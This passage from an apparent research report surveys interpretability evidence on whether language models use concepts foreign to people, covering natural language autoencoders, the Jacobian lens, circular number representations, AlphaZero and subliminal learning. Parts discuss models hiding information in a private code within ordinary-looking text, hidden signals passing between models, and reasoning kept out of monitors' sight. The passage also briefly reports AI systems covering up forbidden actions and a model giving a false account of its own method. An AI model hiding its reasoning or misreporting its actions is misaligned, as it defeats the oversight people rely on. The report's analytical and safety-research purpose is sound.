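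Reinforcement learning then raised FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. The verbalizer's reward is higher when the reconstructor gets closer to the original activation, and training makes highly rewarded descriptions more likely. The reconstructor keeps training on the verbalizer's latest descriptions. FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the training added about the same amount, and some of the missing 20 to 40 percent may only reflect where training stopped. The researchers rescale every activation to length 1 so that a few tokens with massive activations don't dominate the score.

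The FVE measures how much of an activation can be reconstructed from a text description, including whatever the reconstructor can infer from that text. The reconstructor is itself a language model built from the same layers. If a description quoted the input word for word, the reconstructor could in principle recompute almost the whole activation, including any alien concept that those layers had derived from the input, even though the description explained none of it. Real descriptions contain a good deal of quotation, or attempted quotation. An FVE of 0.7 therefore does not mean that a reader of the descriptions would understand 70 percent of what the activations contain, and it sets no limit on how much of an activation is foreign to people.

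### Confabulation and hidden codes

Some claims in the descriptions are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet about someone who sees a carrot and has to grab it. The description correctly mentioned rhyming verse and a rabbit, but also included a line about painting in a white jacket, which appears nowhere in the prompt. They call these false claims confabulations. The general theme is usually right even when a detail is invented. A description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. A king's name probably moves the reconstruction towards the right dynasty, so the reward for a wrong name can still be fairly high. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, and the researchers read the descriptions for repeated themes rather than details.

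A harder problem is that the training objective doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean. If a semicolon in a certain place helped the reconstructor, the verbalizer would earn a higher reward for putting it there. The two models could end up with a private code inside text that looks like ordinary English. To prevent this, the researchers rely on the warm start and on a penalty that discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far. The descriptions keep the style of the original summaries, with short paragraphs under bold headings, but they could still contain a code.

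Paraphrasing the descriptions would test whether they carry information in a code rather than in their ordinary meaning. Suppose FVE is 0.7, and another model rewrites every description in different words. If FVE falls only to 0.68, the ordinary meaning carries nearly all the information. If it falls to 0.4, most of what reinforcement learning added depends on the exact wording. The reconstructor should first be trained on some paraphrases, because an unfamiliar style alone could lower FVE. A large drop would also be relevant to alien concepts, because a distinction that English has no words for might well reach the reconstructor through odd wording.

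Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have other evidence that at least some of the words carry their usual meaning. They took the description of the model's activation at the end of the carrot couplet's first line and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When they scaled up the difference enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings for the couplet. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. They also tested only a few topic words, so the rest of the text could still contain a code.

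The descriptions also became more informative during training, for instance about a user's gender or occupation where the context implied it. One set of descriptions led researchers to a discovery about the training data, which a code readable only by the reconstructor would not have done. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model gave too much weight to the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language.

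### The Jacobian lens

An NLA's verbalizer is a separately trained model, so its descriptions come from outside the model being studied. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) investigate which words the model itself is disposed to produce by measuring how small changes to an activation affect its output. They use the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which Shone and Dunlap used to read the outputs of neurons.

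Write **x**(t) for the activation at some layer and token position t, and **z**(t′) for the residual stream at the end of the model at the same or a later position t′. The Jacobian ∂**z**(t′)/∂**x**(t) is a table of rates. Each entry gives the change in one number of **z** for a small change in one number of **x**. The researchers average this table over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

J = average of ∂**z**(t′)/∂**x**(t) over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

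To read an activation, they multiply it by J and then apply the steps the model normally uses to choose a word:

lens(**x**) = softmax(U norm(J**x**))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, U is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens. Each row of the product UJ is a direction in activation space that corresponds to one token, which Gurnee and colleagues call the token's lens vector.

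Averaging separates a model's general tendency to produce a word from its use of that word in one context. For example, a direction might make the recipe model write "dessert" in one recipe only because that word comes next. If the direction has no such effect across a thousand other prompts, it contributes little to the lens vector for "dessert". However, if a direction makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero, and the lens misses it.

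The top-ranked tokens often name something that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" ranks high in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's readings for "spider" and "ant", leaving the rest unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. When they traced Claude Opus 4.5's calculation of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 through the layers, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top in that order.

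### A small part of the activation with most of the effect

There are more lens vectors than dimensions, so some combination of them can probably reproduce any activation. A definition of what is verbalizable therefore has to limit how many vectors can be combined. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of all weighted sums of at most *k* lens vectors, with no negative weights and *k* usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation is the point in this set closest to the activation.

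In a typical activation from the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors are active beyond what chance would produce, which is why that number was chosen. Those vectors explain at most 10 percent more of the variance than the same number of random directions. In roughly the first third of the network, the lens returns mostly noise. In the last few layers, it mainly predicts the next token.

For individual concepts, the researchers also recorded the activation just before Sonnet 4.5 answered a request to talk about the concept, then subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. The J-space part, using up to 16 lens vectors, accounted for a median of 6 to 7 percent of the variance in the result.

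To find out which part matters, they asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the representation of its choice with that of another item, for example soccer with rugby. A trial succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs. In a separate experiment, they swapped the unspoken middle step in 90 two-step questions like the one about the spider. These trials succeeded if the answer matching the new step became the model's most likely output. In this second experiment, the J-space part held roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variance.

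| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the concept's representation | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the representation | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the relevant lens readings held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The naming experiment favours the J-space by design, because lens vectors are the directions that most affect which words come out. The two-step questions are better evidence, since the model never has to say the middle step. Most of the remaining effect on these questions also depended on the J-space. Success fell from 28 to 6 percent when the researchers held the lens readings fixed, which stopped later layers from writing the concept back into the J-space.

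The swaps in the naming experiment were all the same size, although the J-space part of a concept's representation is normally only a little over a quarter as long as the remainder. The experiment therefore compares the parts' directions, not how much each part normally contributes. In a related test, the researchers injected a concept and asked the model what it had noticed. The remainder produced few correct reports even at several times the strength, so its weak effect on reports isn't just due to injection strength.

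To test what depends on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed it by deleting the ten most active lens directions at every token, except any for words the model was about to say. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model classified sentiment, judged whether sentences were grammatical and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

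### Adjectives the model doesn't name

The part of an activation outside the J-space can hold concepts that people understand, so its existence isn't alarming by itself. Gurnee and colleagues describe an example. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective and asked it to predict that word. It answered "unacceptable", an adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" ranked high at any position in the passage. When they asked for the next word's part of speech instead, the model answered correctly, and tokens related to "adjective" ranked high at three positions in the same passage.

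The model must have represented the part of speech in both cases, because its predictions were consistent with it. Whether the name entered the J-space depended only on the question. The same was true of verb tense, British and American spelling, singular and plural, formality, and tone. A linear probe confirmed this for tense. Even after the researchers removed the J-space part of the probe, a past-tense sentence raised the probe's reading by six standard deviations, while "past" remained far down the lens's ranking.

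Line length behaves the same way. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it breaks its own lines at about the right column, even though no numbers rank high in the lens. Swapping any readings in the forties for readings in the sixties doesn't change where the lines break. When the model is asked how long a line is, numbers appear in the lens at many positions, and the same swap changes its answer from 46 to 65.

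Adjectives, the past tense and the number of characters in a line are familiar concepts, but the model used all of them without being ready to name them. English speakers similarly put "big" before "red" without thinking of the rule. So a figure of 10 percent for the J-space doesn't mean that the other 90 percent of an activation is beyond human understanding.

A word's presence in the J-space also doesn't show that the model is using it for the task at hand. On passages in Spanish, "Spanish" ranked high whatever the researchers asked. When they replaced it with "French", the model named French as the language of the passage and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, though someone reading only the lens would have predicted a switch to French.

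### Features outside the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also sorted SAE features by how closely they matched the J-space. They ran each feature's direction through the lens and used excess kurtosis to measure how far a few tokens stood out from the rest. After they excluded features that mainly make the model say a particular word next, at most about 15 percent of the dictionary in any layer passed their threshold for belonging to the J-space.

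One feature that passed was for numerical limits and ranges. It was active on phrases such as "strictly positive", its top tokens were forms of "limit" in several languages, and its kurtosis was 20.9. The features that failed mostly concerned grammar and the structure of text. One was active on the variable in a loop that counts down, another on the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and a third on section headings in academic papers. Their kurtosis was 0.5 or less, and their top tokens had no obvious connection to the text they were active on.

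Gurnee and colleagues write that such features have no nameable concept behind them. That is true if a name has to be a single word, but each of the three has a clear description. They are concepts without short names, like the recipe model's feature for unused ingredients that would spoil overnight. The examples are a selection, and the labels come from automated interpretation, so some of the many features outside the J-space may have poor descriptions or none. The researchers also warn that an SAE feature can mix material from inside and outside the J-space. Still, the typical feature the model can't verbalize seems mundane.

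### Why the two figures can both be right

An NLA can use whole paragraphs to describe an activation, and its reconstructor has learned a great deal about how text affects the model. The J-space is limited to about 25 single tokens, combined only by addition. If an NLA's description mentioned that an adjective had to come next, the reconstructor could rebuild that part of the activation whether or not "adjective" was in the J-space. A large share of an activation can therefore be recovered from text even when only a small share is in the form that the model uses for its own reports.

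The NLA and J-space figures are measured differently, so the gap of 50 to 70 percentage points between them can't be read as the share of an activation that people can describe but the model can't verbalize. The NLA figures come from activations rescaled to length 1 and compare the reconstruction with the average activation, whereas the J-space figure counts only what exceeds a set of random directions. The layers and models also differ.

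In one transcript where the tools gave different results, Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt reached the word "vodka", the first detail with any Russian association. When Gurnee and colleagues gave an AI investigator the J-lens instead, it found no tokens specific to Russian at those early positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had changed "vodka" to "champagne" and still got an answer in Russian, so something earlier in the prompt was probably responsible. This makes it less likely that the NLA was confabulating. The J-lens result may mean that the model represented the user's supposed language without being ready to name it, or the lens may have missed it because the investigator saw only the top 25 tokens at a single layer.

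### Words the lens doesn't have

The J-space's share is small partly because each lens vector belongs to a single token, and many familiar words consist of several. "Blackmail" shows up only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". A concept that takes a whole phrase to express may be spread over so many tokens that none of them stands out.

Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens to reduce this problem. They listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that led up to each word without using it. The average activation at the end of these passages, after some corrections, gives a direction for the word, however many tokens it has. On questions with an unstated intermediate step that was a word of one to four tokens, the template lens worked about equally well at every length, while the J-lens became much worse as the words got longer. In one test, swapping the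 direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German.

An oracle lens finds its own phrases. It resembles an NLA, but its reconstructor learns a direction for each phrase in advance and then stays fixed, and the reconstruction has to be a sum of those directions. This leaves less room for a private code. In Claude Haiku 4.5, it explained 31 percent of the variance on average, after a rescaling that makes all directions vary about equally. Because of the rescaling, this figure can't be compared directly with the 10 percent for the J-space, but the phrases were often more informative. At an ordinary-looking word in one email, they referred to exposing an affair as leverage, while the J-lens gave only "black".

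Numbers may be another case in which the model's own directions differ from the lens vectors. When the researchers swapped one country for another in questions about capitals, languages and similar facts, the model gave the right new answer in 42 of 48 attempts. The same swap with small numbers failed all 48 times. Small numbers are a familiar concept, and the lens may be missing them because the model handles them outside the J-space, or because it represents them inside the J-space along directions that the lens vectors don't match.

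None of these extensions could name a concept that people have no phrase for. The best place to look for one may be among the readouts that make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes couldn't interpret the top tokens, even in the middle layers. They don't know whether the cause is noise, a concept without a single-token name, or meaningful content they failed to recognise, and they haven't studied these cases systematically.

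Ayonrinde and Lindsey introduced a version called the J++ lens in October to reduce the noise from averaging over positions. It sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. It finds the unspoken steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, so some readouts that once looked meaningless may now be clear. It also filters out tokens that seem spurious, which makes the results more readable but might remove the tokens produced by a concept that has no word of its own.

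A readable token can also mislead. The lens vector for "dessert" is the direction that makes the model more likely to output "dessert", but the model's concept of dessert may differ from the reader's. If it includes honey-glazed ham, "dessert" will rank high on ham recipes, and a reader might mistake this for noise.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, who supervised the work on the J-lens, announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing goal of fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and turning its internal activity into text has been more practical. Anthropic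 now runs production monitors based on tools that do this, although the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

Other reasons for the change concern the models. Researchers have mostly watched for trouble by reading a model's output and written reasoning, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. AI systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model represented internally when it acted. NLAs and the J-lens have already helped expose aims that researchers deliberately trained into models.

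Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A mechanism can have too many parts to follow even if every part is familiar, so the difficulty of explaining a model completely is not evidence that the unexplained part is foreign to people. But the tools that now receive more attention always produce descriptions in human words, whether or not the words fit. A concept that people lack would probably appear in the tools' output as a vague description, a made-up detail or a meaningless token, and a team looking for quick, practical results has little reason to investigate any of these.

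## Documented cases of unfamiliar concepts and procedures

Most of the evidence that models use unfamiliar concepts or procedures comes from small tasks, such as adding two numbers or deciding where a line of text should end. Researchers know the right answers to such tasks, so they can trace how a model reaches them and compare its method with a person's. The language models studied this way usually worked with ordinary quantities but used unfamiliar procedures. The best evidence of concepts that were new to people comes from a chess program.

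### Weekdays in a circle

Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found this by sorting the features of a GPT-2 SAE into groups with similar directions. They rebuilt activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. One group placed the seven days in order around a circle, and two others did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Each circle was spread over many SAE features, so someone labelling the features one at a time could have missed the circles.

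The researchers also scored 1,000 groups on how hard it was to split each shape into simpler parts. The three calendar groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th, so 25 other groups scored higher than the lowest-ranked calendar group. The researchers don't know why they found so few other shapes that made sense, but they say they may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring groups. Those groups would be a sensible place to look for unfamiliar concepts.

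The circles affect larger models' answers. Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" When they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average, the answer shifted almost as much as when they replaced the whole activation in an early layer. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as random guessing would.

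Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. It does not do this by rotating around a circle on which each month takes up 30 degrees. With that method, August would be at 240 degrees, and adding 180 degrees for six months would give 420, which is one full turn plus 60, or February.

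Both methods give the same answer, so the researchers had to look at the intermediate step. They took part of the activation from a question about months and inserted it while the model was working on an ordinary sum. The model then tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. Two questions with the answer September produced 9 or 21, depending on the question's sum, although both numbers would be the same point on a circle of months. Even when the model gave the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, it had computed the correct sum of 30 in 63 percent of the tests. It often had difficulty converting the sum to a month.

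These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because the model can still use the circle to identify the month named in the question. But anyone who inferred the model's procedure from the circle would have been wrong. The concepts are familiar, and so is base-10 addition. Using base-10 addition on the calendar is unusual, though a person could learn the method quickly.

A circle also contains points between the days. A model that used the point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday might have a concept that people have no word for. Engels and colleagues saw a hint of this in Mistral, where "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days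 were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did.

Gupta and colleagues then pushed the activation halfway to a neighbouring day while the model predicted the hour at which a train would leave. This changed the prediction by about a minute at most, while an equally large push in a direction outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. As a prompt became more evenly balanced between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed near one day's angle, rather than moving to an angle between them.

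Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states for the weekdays, which happen to lie in a ring. Weekdays are discrete, so the result may not carry over to a continuous quantity such as colour, which they leave for future work. The result is still a reason for caution when searching for alien concepts by studying shapes, because a smooth curve drawn through a few known points will always include points that nobody has a name for, and the model may not use any of them.

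### Adding 36 and 59

Ordinary numbers also lie on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. These models represent a number by its position on several circles together with its position along a straight line, a combination the researchers call a generalized helix. On a circle of period *T*, the number *a* has the angle

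angle = 360° × *a* / *T*

Numbers that differ by *T* therefore share a position. The main periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle of period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the circle of period 10 gives the last digit.

To add two numbers on a circle, a model can add their angles. For 36 + 59, the positions are:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Total | Position of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
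| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 95 |

On the circle of period 100, the angles for 36 and 59 are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers on this circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so an error of 5 degrees would change the reading from 95 to about 96.4. On the circle of period 10, neighbours are 36 degrees apart, so the same error would leave the reading closest to 5. Together, the two readings give 95, the only number near 96.4 that ends in 5.

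Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that do much of this work for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. When they switched these neurons off, accuracy on addition fell from 95 to 24 percent. When they switched off all the other neurons in that layer's MLP instead, accuracy was still 86 percent. The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. Each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream, which suits the task because the cosine of a sum of angles consists of products:

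cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

Knowing the procedure helps predict the model's mistakes. Two of the 28 neurons handle the circle of period 2. Without them, the model shifted some probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, as one would expect if it could no longer tell odd from even. Someone who assumed the model added column by column and carried digits would have had no reason to expect this.

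Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, which presents the same findings for a wider audience, says that a set of circles "probably seems like an alien solution" but that mathematicians know the technique well as Fourier decomposition. In this report's classification, it is an unfamiliar procedure made of familiar concepts, namely remainders and angles. The account is also only partial, because Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to change the model's answers through them, and they haven't worked out how the model converts 14 to February.

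The models also seem to represent numbers in some way that the helix does not capture and that nobody has described. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation for a number with the helix's approximation of it and measured how much this raised the model's score for the correct answer. On addition, the rise was 7.21 for the helix, 6.13 for a general statistical summary with as many dimensions, and 8.34 for the full activation. On multiplication by 1.5, it was 5.16 for the helix and 6.65 for the statistical summary.

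Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). One path estimates the answer as roughly 92. The other uses a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The mechanism they traced involves no carrying, and the 9 in 95 comes from the estimate. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do them without such guidance. Researchers can't rely on a model's description to judge how human its procedure is, because the model can describe a human method while using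 another. The false account doesn't make Claude's procedure more foreign, though, since people also estimate and memorise.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 also shows how easily an ordinary concept can look foreign when it has no label. The feature is active in tables of astronomical measurements, in columns of business costs and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, passages in which a reader would probably see nothing in common. In the citation, the model has to predict the year of publication, which is 1959 plus 36, or 1995, because the journal's volumes count up from 1959. The researchers could explain the feature because they had first seen it at work in a plain sum.

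### Where a line should end

Many texts in a model's training data have lines of a fixed width. To continue one of them, a model has to predict where the next line break goes, although it receives only a list of tokens, not an image of the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. "Tin" would fit, but "aluminum" needs ten characters with its full stop and the space before it, so the model starts a new line.

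The researchers first tried probes and made little progress. They later realised that they had been looking for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, much as others had with "black" and "white" in Othello. Dictionary features led them towards the right quantities. Ten features are active at different distances along the line, one of them between roughly 35 and 55 characters and the next between 45 and 65. At most distances, two features are active at once, and their relative strengths give a more exact position.

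A single curve underlies these features. The researchers averaged the activations for each length from 1 to 150 characters and found that the averages lie along a curve that twists through about six dimensions. This shape keeps neighbouring lengths distinct without making any activation very large. On a straight line, either the longest lengths would need enormous activations or neighbouring lengths would be too close together to tell apart.

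A curve also makes comparison easier because the model can rotate it. The model represents the width of the earlier lines on a second curve. Certain attention heads rotate the two curves so that a count of 45, for example, lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the match strongest when the line is nearly full. One head alone can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can do so together. Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions, so a simple threshold can separate words that fit from words that don't.

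Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by replacing the model's count with the average activation for a different count, which changed where the model broke the line. They also found character sequences that disrupt the counting, which they compare to visual illusions.

This method has parallels in animals, although no person would describe it as their way of noticing the edge of a page. Mice have place cells, which fire in particular locations, and boundary cells, which fire at particular distances from a wall. The features also cover wider ranges as the count grows, much as many animals' number sense becomes less exact for larger numbers. The quantity is familiar, but the individual features are concepts without short names, such as "about 35 to 55 characters into the line". People did not know the procedure until a research team found it.

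### Chess concepts that grandmasters learned

The clearest case of people learning concepts from a machine involves AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) investigates whether AlphaZero had concepts that people lacked and whether top players could learn them.

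They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. For each candidate, they searched for the direction **v** that solves

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|, subject to the conditions that define the concept

The minimisation favours directions with few nonzero entries, which excludes irrelevant information. Many of the conditions came from sequences of moves in AlphaZero's search, so a concept could describe a plan as well as a feature of one position.

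The researchers then applied two filters. A concept had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. It also had to be teachable to another AI system that lacked it, which the researchers measured by whether the second system played better on relevant positions. For each concept that passed, they chose positions that illustrated it and turned them into puzzles.

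Four leading grandmasters, some of them former world champions, tried the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and were tested again. All four became better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. In one position, most players would continue their attack on the king's side of the board by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank and regroups on the other side. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated such plans.

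The experiment compared each player's results before and after studying the moves, so practice with this kind of puzzle could account for some of the improvement. The sample was also very small, with only four players. Even so, the experiment comes closer to a proper test of foreignness than most work on language models, because the players had to apply what they learned to positions themselves.

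Schut and colleagues report that the concepts often combine known chess ideas in ways that break with traditional principles. They conjecture that people learn which ideas belong to which kinds of position and that AlphaZero isn't bound by those habits. If so, most of the examples are either concepts without short names or familiar concepts used in an unfamiliar procedure. None was beyond human understanding, but the method was unlikely to find one that was, because the teachability filter removed concepts that another network couldn't learn and the search could miss any concept that isn't a single direction. The researchers also used human games as a record of what people know, but players may understand ideas they seldom use.

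### Protein and genome models

Models trained on proteins or DNA are another possible source of new concepts. They resemble language models in design, but they process sequences of amino acids or DNA bases instead of text. Peng and colleagues mention several projects that have applied SAEs to these biological models. The models have no human descriptions to learn from, so any match between their features and biologists' concepts must come from patterns in the sequences.

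Biologists can compare a feature with database annotations, which record, for example, where a protein binds to a metal. A mismatch may only mean that the database is incomplete. If a feature is active on 40 proteins and 39 of them have the same annotation, the last one probably should have it too. A feature that matches no annotation on any protein is more interesting, but it could still combine two known properties or follow a known pattern that the database leaves out. If further study explains the feature, it was unlabelled or lacked a short name. Only a feature that such study fails to explain might suggest something more foreign.

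These cases are weak evidence about text models, which learn from biologists' writing as well as from any sequences in their training data. For example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a protein's raw sequence, the J-lens shows words for the protein's biological function. The model has connected a pattern few people could recognise by eye to a concept biologists already have.

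### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except properly formatted numbers from its output, then trained a second model, the student, on what was left. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes showed the same preference for cats. Students that didn't share the teacher's starting model generally did not pick up the preference.

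A short calculation shows why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose the student has weights **θ** and the teacher has weights **θ** + **Δ**, where **Δ** is a small change that gave the teacher its trait. For any input, let G be the table of rates at which the outputs change with the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about G**Δ**. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

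ηGᵀG**Δ**

where η is a small positive number. The dot product of this change with **Δ** is η‖G**Δ**‖², which can't be negative. The step therefore moves the student partly in the teacher's direction, or not at all, whatever the input is about. If the student had started from unrelated weights, its outputs would differ from the teacher's for many other reasons, and the argument would fail. It is only a rough guide to the experiment with numbers, in which a prompt gave the teacher its trait and its weights stayed the same.

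The calculation gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines it mainly in Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers often train models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them, whose rank limits how complicated it can be. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves in its answers, the figure was 20.8 percent at rank 8, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 22 percent at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

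Subliminal learning also depended on the wording around the numbers. Qwen's default instructions begin by identifying the model as Qwen. When the researchers trained the student with those instructions and tested it without them, the figure at rank 32 was only 12.9 percent. Most of the effect came from LoRA's changes to how the model processed the word "Qwen." Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on a trait. They couldn't check this for OpenAI's models, in which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect consistently, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training service.

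Subliminal learning passes a familiar concept between models, a liking for cats or wolves, so it doesn't prove that models share concepts people can't see. People can't read the trace this liking leaves in the numbers, but the trace isn't a concept in the usual sense. If it were, a capable model with different weights should be able to learn it from the same examples, just as different people can learn what "irreversible" means. The trace seems to reflect accidental connections within one set of weights, so it fits none of the five senses of "alien" very well.

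The effect is a practical problem for anyone who reads a model's output to find out what it contains. The two models in a natural language autoencoder also share a starting point, so a hidden signal could pass between them. This is another reason to test the autoencoder's descriptions by paraphrasing them.

### Olah's conjecture about stronger models

These cases could all be early signs of an effect that grows as models become more capable. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer in the study of individual neurons, has conjectured that the simplest models are easy to understand, while somewhat stronger models have muddled concepts because they can't yet represent better ones. He suggests that models' abstractions become clearer as they approach human ability and increasingly alien once they pass it.

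Some evidence supports the stage at which concepts become clearer. Cammarata found that better architecture made the last layer of a vision model almost entirely interpretable. In language models, Anthropic's researchers gave the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese to Claude 3.5 Haiku and to a smaller model. For each pair of translations, they divided the number of features active on both by the number active on either. This proportion was more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model, so Haiku's concepts depend less on particular words. This doesn't prove that they are closer to human concepts, because an alien concept could also be the same in three languages. But the examples the researchers traced were ordinary, such as the idea that "large" is the opposite of "small".

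Other comparisons across model sizes show little change. Liu and Deng found that almost the same share of features had a clear effect on output words in the two sizes of Gemma 2, and Cammarata's neuron audits gave similar results for much larger models. If concepts were much more alien in the largest of these models, one might expect more neurons to have no recognisable function. However, neither measure would detect a familiar concept with shifted boundaries. Comparisons across sizes also tend to change more than size, since a larger model often gets a different dictionary. A larger model can also be harder to follow simply because it uses more neurons for each token, as inneratom-ai found, even if none of them is alien.

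There is much less evidence for the last stage. AlphaZero is far stronger than any human player, and some of its concepts were new to grandmasters, as the conjecture predicts. But the grandmasters could learn them, and the study didn't compare weaker and stronger versions of the program. AlphaZero also learned without human examples, so its unfamiliar concepts may be due as much to how it was trained as to how well it plays. Reinforcement learning is now a large part of training language models too, so AlphaZero is more relevant to them than it once was.

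Superhuman performance alone is poor evidence of alien concepts. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of it: greater computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. Language models now outperform experts at some tasks, but a model could do that using only familiar concepts, by combining more known facts than any one person can remember.

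No one seems to have directly tested a text model for unfamiliar concepts in an area where it surpasses experts. The closest attempt used Hewitt and colleagues' word good_M, from which people learned little. A better test would take several sizes of one model and pick out the features that most affect their answers to problems experts can't solve. Experts and a separate network would then try to learn each feature from the same examples. If Olah is right, the network's advantage over the experts should be small for features from the mid-sized models and greater for those from the largest.

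The hardest part would be establishing that a concept is new. Schut and colleagues could compare AlphaZero with a large archive of human games that it was not trained on. But a text model is trained on a large share of what people have written, so a concept that looks new may come from a specialist's paper that none of the experts has read.

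## Whether representations relevant to goals are foreign

A model with an unfamiliar goal could behave as people expect until its goal and theirs called for different actions. That would make the goal harder to catch than an unfamiliar way of adding 36 and 59, which does little harm because anyone can check the answer. Researchers have looked inside models for representations involved in lying, cheating and blackmail, and most of what they report can be described in familiar terms. How reassuring this is depends on how a model's goals relate to its concepts, and on whether the searches could have found anything unfamiliar.

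### Writing about a goal and having one

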